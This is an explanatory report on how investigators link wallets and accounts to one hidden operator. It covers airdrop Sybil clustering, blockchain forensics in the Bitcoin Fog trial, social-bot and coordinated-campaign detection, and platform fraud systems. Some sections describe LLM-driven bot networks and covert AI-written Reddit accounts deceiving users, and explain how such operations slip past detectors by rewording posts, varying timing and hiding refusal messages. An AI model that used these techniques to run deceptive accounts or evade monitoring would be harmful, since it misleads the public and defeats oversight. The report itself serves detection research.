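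Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does, held its giveaway in March 2023. The Block reports that the analytics company Nansen produced much of the data, and that Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum, looked for clusters of wallets. Nansen's analyst was surprised that, for more than a million wallets, all activity on Arbitrum fell within two days. Such brief use is suspicious, but a curious person who tried the network once would leave the same pattern.

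Arbitrum published its clustering method as *Sybil Detection*. The team first removed exchanges, bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) and other addresses that many strangers use. It then drew two graphs, with addresses as points and payments as lines between them:

- The first graph included every transaction that moved ether.
- The second included only the first transfer of ether into an account and the last transfer out of it, because these often show who funded the account and who emptied it.

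Suppose one wallet sends 30 new accounts their first ether, and all 30 later send their last ether to a single collector. The second graph joins these 32 addresses into one group. The team called a group weakly connected if the lines joined its members regardless of direction, and strongly connected if someone could also follow the payments from any member to any other. This group is only weakly connected, because the money never comes back.

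Some groups were very large because a single payment between strangers can join two groups. The team divided these with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for communities with more links among their members than chance would produce. It then looked for known patterns, such as more than 20 addresses moving funds among themselves, a common source of funds, or similar activity. This check is important because a community that Louvain finds may be a club or a group of friends rather than one owner's wallets.

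The organisers also gave each wallet points to decide who had earned tokens. According to Nansen's *An On Chain Distribution Model for the Arbitrum Community*, analysts studied charts of wallet scores and adjusted the criteria when a provisional list seemed too strict or too loose. They set the thresholds by judgement, without known cases that could have shown how many real users each threshold would exclude.

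The Block says that the clusters were not eligible, but according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil Account*, the organisers treated each suspected cluster as a single recipient and excluded only known Sybil entities entirely. If the foundation is right, a farmer with 100 wallets still received one reward, and 21 strangers wrongly grouped together would have had to share one.

Arbitrum's filter seems to have missed many Sybil addresses. crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks* reports that the security researchers X-explore counted 148,595 Sybil addresses among the recipients and a further 279,328 that appeared to share an owner with another recipient. They estimated that at least 4,000 Sybil groups would receive 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the giveaway. X-explore also had to infer who owned the addresses, so these figures show how far the two methods disagreed, but not what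 share of the true farmers Arbitrum caught.

DL News described another 1,000 wallets under one controller that were about to claim 428,750 tokens, and distinguished them from a cluster of hacked wallets that had also passed the filter. Each cluster had a single controller, but the hacked wallets rightfully belonged to that person's victims. Payment patterns alone might not reveal this difference.

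### LayerZero's bounty and the appeals

Before its 2024 giveaway, LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains, let farmers keep 15% of their tokens if they identified themselves within 14 days. After the offer closed on May 18, the company published a list of suspected Sybil addresses. Qureshi reports in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that the preliminary list contained about 800,000 addresses, or 13% of the six million eligible.

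The confessions could have been valuable as ground truth, because farmers made them by signing messages on the blockchain and gave up most of their reward. But they would have been imperfect, since a nervous user with two honest wallets might also have confessed to be sure of keeping 15%.

LayerZero's definition of a farmer covered more than wallets under shared control. According to The Defiant, it also included repeatedly transferring tiny sums between blockchains and creating worthless NFTs (unique digital tokens) just to move them around. These rules may be a reasonable way to decide who deserves a reward, but a person with a single wallet could do either of these things, so a wallet that breaks the rules is not necessarily part of a cluster.

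The company then invited the public to find more farmers. Under the rules in LayerZero Foundation's *Sybil Report*, a successful reporter received 10% of the tokens that the reported addresses would otherwise have received, and those addresses got nothing. A report had to name at least 20 addresses, prove that one person or organisation controlled them, and use a method that was easy to verify and had a low risk of flagging real users. The foundation did not specify a number for "low", and it kept the final decision.

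Some reports met that standard better than others. Flipside Crypto's *arb sybills on layerzero* flagged many groups of wallets eligible for Arbitrum's giveaway. In some groups, every wallet sent all its Arbitrum tokens to the same exchange wallet, sometimes after the tokens were gathered in one collecting wallet. The report's author considered this sufficient proof. It is persuasive if the tokens went to a private collecting wallet or to one customer's deposit address at the exchange, but much less so if they went to the exchange's central wallet.

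Flipside Crypto's *Finding LayerZero Sybil Clusters* grouped 263 wallets into four clusters by their source of funds and their behaviour. It compared the clusters with patterns that LayerZero and its partners had already flagged, and concluded that this ensured high accuracy. But the comparison shows only that the new accusations resembled the old ones. If the old rules wrongly flagged people who were following a tutorial, the new report would have repeated the mistake.

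Another bounty report gave an example of 200 users who had received money from the exchange KuCoin within one 24-hour period and from a second exchange, OKX, within another. They had also all first used LayerZero within a 24-hour period. Each match alone is weak evidence, because exchanges serve many customers every day. All three together are much harder to explain by chance, though many strangers could still have followed the same popular guide.

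LayerZero soon had more claims than a small team could check carefully. LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, said it had received over 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within a few hours, according to ForkLog. If each appeal concerned a different address on the list of 800,000, people had contested just under 4% of it. That figure isn't an error rate, because farmers had nothing to lose by appealing and some innocent owners may not have known they were on the list. The share of appeals that succeeded would be more informative, but it would also depend on what evidence honest people could offer, and it is hard to prove that you don't control somebody else's wallet.

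Nansen later described trying to avoid such errors in another giveaway. It raised its thresholds and tolerated small farmers to target larger, more automated operations, typically with around 20 connected wallets. It still flagged 516,960 of 1,297,203 addresses, almost 40%. A threshold like this protects families and people with a few wallets, but a farmer who knows the threshold can split 100 wallets into unconnected groups of ten.

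### Can clustering convince a court?

Someone wrongly flagged in a giveaway loses free tokens, but prosecutors in *United States v. Sterlingov* used clustering to help put a man in prison. Roman Sterlingov was accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pools users' bitcoin to hide where it came from. Analysts used Reactor, a Chainalysis program, to assign more than 900,000 addresses to the service.

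Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes three methods that Reactor uses: applying the co-spend rule, looking for patterns of behaviour specific to one service, and using information from outside the blockchain, such as leaked data and court documents.

The defence argued that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor and that it had no known error rate. CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reports that Chainalysis's own witness, Elizabeth Bisbee, could not give the court statistical error rates or name a published paper showing that Reactor was accurate. The company reportedly judged the software's accuracy by customer feedback instead.

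The defence also had an expert report from CipherTrace, a competitor of Chainalysis. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis the Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*, CipherTrace alleged that Bisbee's report had misidentified several change addresses and that Chainalysis customers had complained about errors. Its rivalry with Chainalysis is a reason to treat the unnamed customers' complaints with caution. The claim about change addresses is more useful because another expert can check it on the public ledger.

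Under American law, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under the *Daubert* test, named after a Supreme Court case, the judge considers whether others have tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether experts in the field accept it. Judges can weigh these factors flexibly. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* notes that earlier disputes about blockchain analysis had mostly concerned search warrants, which require less reliable evidence than a trial does.

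Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence on February 29, 2024. In considering whether Reactor had been tested, he relied on manual tracing and on a rival program that had produced similar, though slightly different, results. He accepted that Reactor had not been peer reviewed, but found that academics widely approved of its underlying techniques, particularly the co-spend rule. That approval supports the second method less, because its patterns are specific to each service and Chainalysis chose them privately.

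Moss accepted that Chainalysis had compiled no error rates, but he pointed to an absence of false positives and to evidence that the software was conservative, tending to leave out addresses that belonged in a cluster. Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst, testified that he had used Reactor since 2016 and that records subpoenaed from exchanges regularly confirmed its results. These subpoenas do test the software, since an exchange can reply that an address isn't its own. But they test clusters that belong to exchanges, which may behave differently from a mixer trying to avoid detection.

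The government also said that a cooperating defendant in another matter had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found that 99.9146% were correct. If Reactor had been equally precise for Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would have been wrong. That would hardly affect an estimate of the mixer's total business, but it could matter a great deal to a person whose only link to a crime was one of those addresses. The 99.9146% figure comes from a single check, so it does not show that the software is as accurate on other services.

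Evidence from Bitcoin Fog itself was more relevant. Undercover agents had sent money through the mixer, and Scholl's manual tracing confirmed that Reactor had attributed the addresses correctly. Sterlingov's pretrial testimony also matched Reactor's results on transfers between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts.

Fortune (2024) found some of the ruling's reasoning circular, including the point that Reactor must be reliable because so many agencies use it. The criticism is fair, because many agencies can buy the same flawed product. But the ruling also relied on undercover transactions, which would have been good evidence even if no other agency had used the software.

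Even a perfect cluster would have shown only that the addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. To argue that Sterlingov ran it, prosecutors also used forum posts, IP addresses, materials found in his possession and conventional tracing of payments. A jury convicted him on March 12, 2024, and he received a sentence of 150 months, according to *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia).

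The Rage reported that the appeal hearing in May 2026 mainly concerned whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place. The appeals court then upheld the conviction and, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable. Prosecutors can cite that decision in later cases, but it did not establish the error rate for Reactor that the defence had asked for.

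### When an agent holds the wallet

An AI agent needs only a private key to control a wallet, and it can generate one in less than a second. The sender who wrote to Schneier under the name Tenner claimed to have a wallet containing $4.75 on Base, a network that uses Ethereum's account design. The co-spend and change rules therefore wouldn't help investigators trace that wallet, but the first payment into it might.

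If the $4.75 came from a private wallet, an investigator could look for other accounts funded by the same wallet, which might reveal several agents with one operator. If it came from an exchange, the ledger would lead only to the exchange's main wallet, and the investigator would need the exchange's records to identify the customer. Later deposits would be weaker evidence of who operated the agent, because Tenner was trying to earn money from strangers, and a customer who pays an agent does not control it.

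Agents also create a new way for shared funding to mislead investigators. A company that sells ready-made agents may send each one a small starting balance from the same wallet. The agents may then use the same software to make similar transactions in the same order. A method like Arbitrum's could group hundreds of them as one farm, even if each had a different operator. To avoid this, investigators would have to identify and exclude these companies' wallets, as Arbitrum's team did with exchanges.

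The ledger provides even less evidence about who decided to make a payment. A valid signature proves that somebody or something used the key. Anyone else with administrative access to Tenner's rented server could copy a key stored there. The agent, its operator or a thief could therefore have decided to make a transfer from the wallet.

Some wallets reveal more because they are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. Such a contract can give one key full control and let a second key spend only small amounts. If an agent uses the second key, the contract shows that somebody else controls the wallet, and may show the address of that person's key. But a business could give an employee the same kind of limited key, so the limit does not prove that a program is spending the money.

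Current clustering methods also offer no tested way to tell an agent from a simple script. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built ARTEMIS, a neural network that analyses the links between wallets to find people farming NFT airdrops. Those people might work by hand, run a script or use an agent. In the Arbitrum and LayerZero hunts, investigators likewise checked whether wallets were Sybil accounts, but did not sort them by what kind of program, if any, controlled them.

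The timing and amounts of transfers may help show whether a wallet is run by a person or a program. A wallet that makes the same transfer every ten minutes for a month is probably automated, while one that stops every night may belong to a person. A language model could vary its timing or react to news, which would make it look more human than a script. But it could also write a script to make the payments, and the ledger would then record the script's regular pattern and no sign of the model.

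## Can bot detection find many accounts run by one operator?

Many agents never use a blockchain, but they still post, reply and follow other accounts. Social media researchers have studied automated accounts for more than a decade, using some methods to test whether a single account is automated and others to test whether a group of accounts is acting together. Either can be true without the other, since a newspaper's automatic headline feed works alone and twenty people in an office can run a coordinated campaign by hand. An investigator looking for one operator's accounts has to compare accounts with each other, but the best-known bot detection tool scored them one at a time.

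### Scoring one account

That tool was Botometer, which opened to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot. It compared a Twitter account with known bots on more than 1,000 features (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, these covered personal data, friends, social networks, timing, language and emotion. Volunteers had labelled some of the training accounts by hand. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, estimated the probability that a new account was a bot (*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, 2020).

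Researchers who wanted to classify an account as a bot or not had to choose a threshold score. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found published studies that had used thresholds as far apart as 0.43 and 0.76. They tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that a person could classify easily, including 1,018 German and American politicians and 955 bots, most of them self-declared. They also included accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled, and collected scores daily for three months in 2019.

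When the accounts were resampled to imitate Twitter, with 15% bots, Botometer had 59% precision and 20% recall at a threshold of 0.76. Among 100,000 accounts, it would therefore find 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 people, who would be 2.5% of all the people but 41% of the flagged accounts. For a mixture of German politicians and bots, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

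Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots. One had set her account to copy her Facebook posts automatically, but most of the others had been inactive. Scores also drifted enough over the three months that 27% of the accounts in the larger bot sample were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Two researchers who looked up the same bot in different weeks could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

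Version 4 did much better in tests. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that it had an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so guessing would give 0.5. But AUC doesn't depend on how rare bots are, so a detector can have a high AUC and low precision. On the same collection of accounts, version 3 had a respectable AUC of 0.85 but a precision of 59%.

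Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found none that met their definition, which required a malicious operator who wanted to manipulate public opinion. Some of the accounts may have been automated, since a harmless weather feed would not have counted. The result still undermines the studies they examined, because many of those studies claimed to measure manipulation.

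Bot detectors had looked accurate partly because the test data were too easy. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) classified one popular dataset with 98% accuracy by checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the test separated accounts by source rather than by automation. In another dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published model.

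Hays and colleagues then trained a model on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. For six of the ten, balanced accuracy, which gives bots and humans equal weight, was between 52% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the better results came from datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. *Social Bots* (2023) therefore advises researchers to label a fresh batch of accounts from the setting they want to study, but an investigator facing a new kind of agent may have no confirmed examples to label.

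### Comparing accounts with one another

Comparison doesn't require labelled examples. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely share, and record its traces for each account, such as links, phrases, hashtags, images or posting times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
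2. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest ties.
5. Treat all accounts that the remaining ties connect, directly or through other accounts, as one group.

Suppose an investigator has data on 1,000 accounts and wants to compare four of them, P, Q, R and S. A trace's weight is log₁₀(1,000/n), where n is the number of accounts that have the trace.

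| Trace | Accounts with it | Weight | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a major news story | 500 | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Popular hashtag | 500 | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Post between 03:10 and 03:12 on Tuesday | 100 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Link to a little-known shop | 10 | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unusual phrase | 10 | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Link to a village choir | 10 | 2 | no | no | no | yes |

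P and Q share the news story, the posting time and the shop, whose squared weights add up to 0.09 + 1 + 4 = 5.09. The same sum is 5.18 for all of P's traces and 9.09 for all of Q's. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, divides the shared sum by the square root of the product of the other two sums. This gives 5.09 ÷ 6.86, or 0.74.

Q and R also score 0.74. P and R score only 0.23, and S scores 0.04 or less with each of the others. With a cut-off of 0.5, the investigator keeps the ties P–Q and Q–R, which put P, Q and R in one group. If all traces had equal weight, P and S would score 0.58, just because both accounts followed the news.

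P and R are in that group only because each resembles Q. If Q's owner is an ordinary customer of the shop who picked up the phrase somewhere else, the method has joined two strangers, much as one mislabelled change address can join two bitcoin owners. A stricter cut-off makes this error less likely but misses more true members. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties when comparing retweets and posting times, and 1% when comparing images.

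### Why fans and activists look coordinated

The method finds accounts that behave alike, but different people can behave alike for many innocent reasons. Readers who press the share button on a news website post identical messages, and activists agree on hashtags. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes can also align people's attention without anyone directing it. It also cites evidence that language-model agents can develop shared conventions by interacting, so agents with different operators might come to behave alike on a site such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

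Pacheco and colleagues found a group of 404 Twitter accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags on October 22, 2018. The accounts had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted to President Trump on its users' behalf when somebody died from gun violence. The method correctly identified that the posts had a common source, but the accounts belonged to the app's users, not to one person.

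Taking turns using the same username is much harder to explain innocently than sharing a slogan, because strangers have little reason to do it. In a log of Botometer requests, Pacheco and colleagues found accounts that passed usernames among themselves. One group of six accounts shared seven names, including both @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides.

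The researchers also checked the bot scores of the accounts in their groups. In two of the three cases they could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of people. People may have run these accounts, or the scores may have been wrong. Either way, an investigator who searched only for accounts with high bot scores would have missed most of the coordinated accounts in those two cases.

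### How fox8 and the Zurich accounts came to light

Pacheco and colleagues had predicted that campaigns would use language models to reword their posts, and by 2023 somebody was doing so on Twitter. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found the accounts because ChatGPT sometimes refused the operator's requests and the software posted the refusals.

Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the group fox8.

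The researchers chose the accounts by their links, so the links are not independent evidence that the accounts belonged together. The follow network is better evidence. The accounts averaged about 14 followers within the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary widely. They were also about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as users in a comparison group, who had posted the same phrase about AI.

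Botometer's recall on the fox8 accounts was close to zero, which is unsurprising because its training data predated ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer also tried OpenAI's detector for AI-written text. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated fox8 from 1,140 human accounts. This worked fairly well on those accounts, but when they applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They examined the 250 with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Short texts caused many of the errors, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

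Human readers wouldn't have done much better. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people identified AI-written text with 50 to 52% accuracy. Finding the fox8 accounts therefore depended on the operator's carelessness. A simple filter for refusal messages would have removed the clue that started the search.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The researchers used models from three companies, chose the best of sixteen drafts for each reply, and posted it after a random delay. They told the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators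 told the forum's users on April 26.

In the announcement *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed 13 accounts that were still active and explained that Reddit had already removed the rest for breaking its rules. If the total was 34, Reddit had removed 21. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. He did not say how, or whether Reddit had noticed the accounts were connected. Reddit could have removed the 21 accounts one by one without ever suspecting a single operator. The moderators learned of the connection from the researchers.

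The public data suggest why outsiders would have struggled to find it. The archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared in the same discussion. The mixture of models would also have weakened any match based on one model's habits. But half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and overall they cited outside sources more and personal experience less than arguments by the forum's human members did. Those patterns are easier to notice when you already have the list of accounts, and an ordinary member who writes careful, well-sourced replies might fit them too.

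### Tests against accounts run by language models

Recent tests differ widely in how well detectors appear to perform. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses both an account's text and its behaviour to detect bots driven by language models, and reports up to 98.46% accuracy. The caution that Hays and colleagues recommended applies to this figure, because detectors have often scored well on a dataset by learning patterns created by the way it was collected. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the human accounts post as often as the bots.

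Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 recruited people and 80 bots. The bots used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about language models. Two conventional detectors, each trained on three standard datasets, were between 39% and 56% accurate. One flagged every account and had a precision of 51%, which implies that about half of the accounts scored were bots and that guessing would have done about as well.

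Participants' reports were 65% accurate when La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to the better reporters, but 38 of the 80 bots went unreported. The detectors improved considerably after retraining on accounts from the same experiment. This supports the advice to label local examples, although the private network's organisers knew which accounts were bots, and real platforms lack that information.

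Both of these tests judged accounts individually. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested whether detectors could find a group. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages, dated March to August 2025, from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers. The channels covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. The researchers added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram itself. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each campaign channel, as cover, and usually four more that promoted a fictional story.

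This gave them ground truth for 20 kinds of campaign, each generated three times. The detectors used the same logic as Pacheco and colleagues, scoring each channel by its five strongest ties to other channels. The figures below are AUCs, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Result in favourable conditions | Result in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
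| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when all channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel has its own wording |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
| Similar words within six hours | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts that repeat distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories without such names |
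| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one campaign post a day |

Shared links were likewise a perfect signal, but only for campaigns that used them. Similarity in meaning between posts was the only signal that found every campaign with four posts a day. The detector used a model to convert each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The model gives a Russian sentence and its English translation similar numbers, so the detector could match channels even when half wrote in Russian and half in English. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels.

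Quiet campaigns were much harder to find than the last row suggests. When each channel promoted a vague story only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the quiet campaign where each channel restated the story in its own style, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, about 32 of them would be flagged along with 8 campaign channels, a precision of 20%.

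The detector's errors were also uneven across types of channel. In that campaign, it flagged about 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect public intelligence reports, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some categories are small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates are uncertain. A plausible explanation is that channels relaying the same news agencies post similar messages every day, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a quiet campaign will also flag them.

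Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram where a language model wrote the posts for every channel. Detection by meaning did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Detection may also be harder on real platforms where many people write with AI, but the simulation exaggerates the problem because one model wrote everything in response to the same news feed. Real users choose different models and have different things to say.

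In the simulation, the detector also wrongly flagged several channels outside the campaign that had seen its story and repeated it in their own words. Similarity cannot distinguish a campaign's accounts from those of people it has persuaded. The researchers suggest looking at account history and at who influenced whom, which would help if the campaign's channels consistently told the story first.

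### What survives when every post is different

Rewording doesn't change whom an account follows or which websites it promotes. Both kinds of evidence helped with fox8, which detectors had failed to identify from its text. But an operator can plan whom its accounts follow as well as when they post. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that detectors that analyse follow networks were 80.5% accurate on one simulated population of language-model bots, 72.7% on another and 61.9% on a third designed to have more realistic connections.

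Websites are more promising for tracing an operator, because somebody has to register and host them. The three sites that fox8 promoted were registered within two days of each other in February 2023. They used the same IP address, apparently shared a design, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The sites therefore probably had the same owner, and the accounts that promoted them were probably run for that owner. Yang and Menczer could not identify the owner because the public registration records hid the name.

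## How do fraud teams connect accounts that share a hidden owner?

The company that sold the three fox8 domain names would normally have had a customer account and a payment record for their hidden owner. Social networks, shops and model providers keep similar records, so their fraud teams, who look for fake and stolen accounts, can compare accounts in ways that outside researchers can't.

A company may have a customer's payment card details, phone number and recovery email (the address used to reset a lost password). It can also log the exact time of sign-up, the IP address of every login, and the device, which it recognises from stored cookies and technical settings.

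### Why a shared card counts for more than a shared office

A fraud team can turn these records into a graph with two kinds of points, accounts and attributes. A line joins an account to each attribute it has used. Here is a small example:

| Account | Card | Device | Login address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card X | Laptop | Office network |
| 2 | Card X | Phone | Office network |
| 3 | Card Y | Phone | Home connection |
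| 4 | Card Z | Tablet | Office network |

Accounts 1 and 2 share a card, and accounts 2 and 3 share a phone. The graph therefore connects account 1 to account 3, although they have no attribute in common. Account 4 shares only the office network.

If 2,000 people work in that office and each has one account, the network's address links 1,999,000 pairs of accounts. If one employee secretly opens nine more, only 45 of roughly two million pairs have the same owner, so a shared office address is almost worthless as evidence by itself. Two accounts that share a card are much more likely to have the same owner, because few unrelated people use the same card. But families share cards, and an employer may pay for a whole team with one. A thief may also use a stolen card on many accounts, in which case the card correctly links the accounts but carries the victim's name.

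Sign-up times can strengthen the weak evidence that a shared IP address provides. Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined an AI video company whose free trial had attracted bots. It found more than 105,000 registration attempts from 251 IP addresses, or about 420 per address. A busy office could produce many sign-ups from one address, but not usually hundreds of attempts for the same free trial.

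### SynchroTrap and accounts that act in step

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system Facebook used to connect accounts by the timing of their actions. Each action has an account, a time and a constraint, which is something the attacker can't easily change, such as one of their few IP addresses or a page that a customer has paid them to promote. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set period of each other, such as an hour.

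The software then divides the number of matched actions by the total number of distinct actions, counting each match once. If two accounts each log in ten times from one address in a week, and eight of those logins match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs above a threshold into clusters, much as Pacheco and colleagues later did. Facebook kept its thresholds secret, but it discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, which keeps most offices where everyone logs in at the same time from being flagged.

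In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists checked random samples and confirmed that 99% to 100% of the accounts were malicious, depending on the activity. In the three activities that Facebook's other systems already covered, those systems had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

These precision figures concern malicious behaviour. The specialists did not establish that each cluster had a single controller, and nobody knew how many malicious accounts the system had missed. Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among those that promoted harmful apps, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners. A fraud team that found such a cluster would have been right to suspect a common controller, but most of the accounts would have been in victims' names.

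Attackers can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more hours or more addresses. Cao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many accounts could escape detection while using one address, but for a week divided into hours, their formula gives more than 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to matter in practice. They argue more convincingly that economics limits attackers, because extra machines cost money and customers who buy followers want them by a deadline. An AI agent could easily vary its timing, but its operator would still have to pay for additional addresses, phone numbers and cards.

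### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook's later system, described in *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), relied less on synchronised actions. It calculated more than 20,000 features for each account from the people, groups, devices and addresses connected to it. A feature might be the average age of a user's friends' accounts, or the number of accounts registered from the same IP address. An attacker can easily edit a profile but has much less control over friends of friends.

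The researchers left out features of the account itself because an earlier experimental model had learned that spammers post links and then flagged almost everyone who posted one. They trained the new system first on tens of millions of rough labels, such as user reports and the results of simple rules, and then on 240,000 accounts that specialists had reviewed.

In a test on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks, the system found 50% of the abusive accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive. However, half of the test accounts were abusive, while the researchers estimated that only 5.2% of active Facebook accounts would have been abusive without the system. At the test's error rates, about half of the accounts flagged on the real network would have been innocent.

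Facebook evidently used a stricter threshold in production, where precision stayed above 97% during a month of checks. The system reduced the share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%. It therefore caught about 27% of the abusive accounts that other defences had missed, which is a substantial improvement on a network with billions of users, though it still missed most of them.

The system also did not identify common owners. It gave each account separate scores for being fake, stolen, or used for spam or scams. Sharing a device with many fake accounts could raise an account's score, but an investigator would still have to check that device's records to decide which accounts belonged together.

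Both systems predate AI agents, and other approaches appeared around the same time. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes how to find accounts controlled by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, even if the accounts post nothing malicious. *TIES* (2020) introduced a Facebook model that learns from the order of an account's interactions, and lists detecting fake accounts and risky advertising payments among its uses. A patent by Levi, Fu and colleagues, *Machine learning and security classification of user accounts*, describes starting from one account and expanding the graph through its connections, which suits an investigator who already has a suspect.

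IP addresses have become less reliable for linking accounts because attackers can rent residential proxies, which send their traffic through ordinary home connections. Okta warns that blocking those addresses risks blocking real customers. Cards, devices and patterns of use have therefore become more important.

### How Anthropic named three companies

Model providers now look among their own customers for accounts that share a hidden owner. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude, and the company does not sell Claude in China.

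A single request for help with data analysis would have looked harmless. Anthropic noticed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. It named the companies on the following evidence:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
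| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The shared payment methods and timing are good evidence that the DeepSeek accounts belonged together, but they don't identify DeepSeek as the operator. Anthropic made that link mainly through request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, but did not say which metadata it used. A work email address that a researcher had verified would be much stronger evidence than a job title or a time zone.

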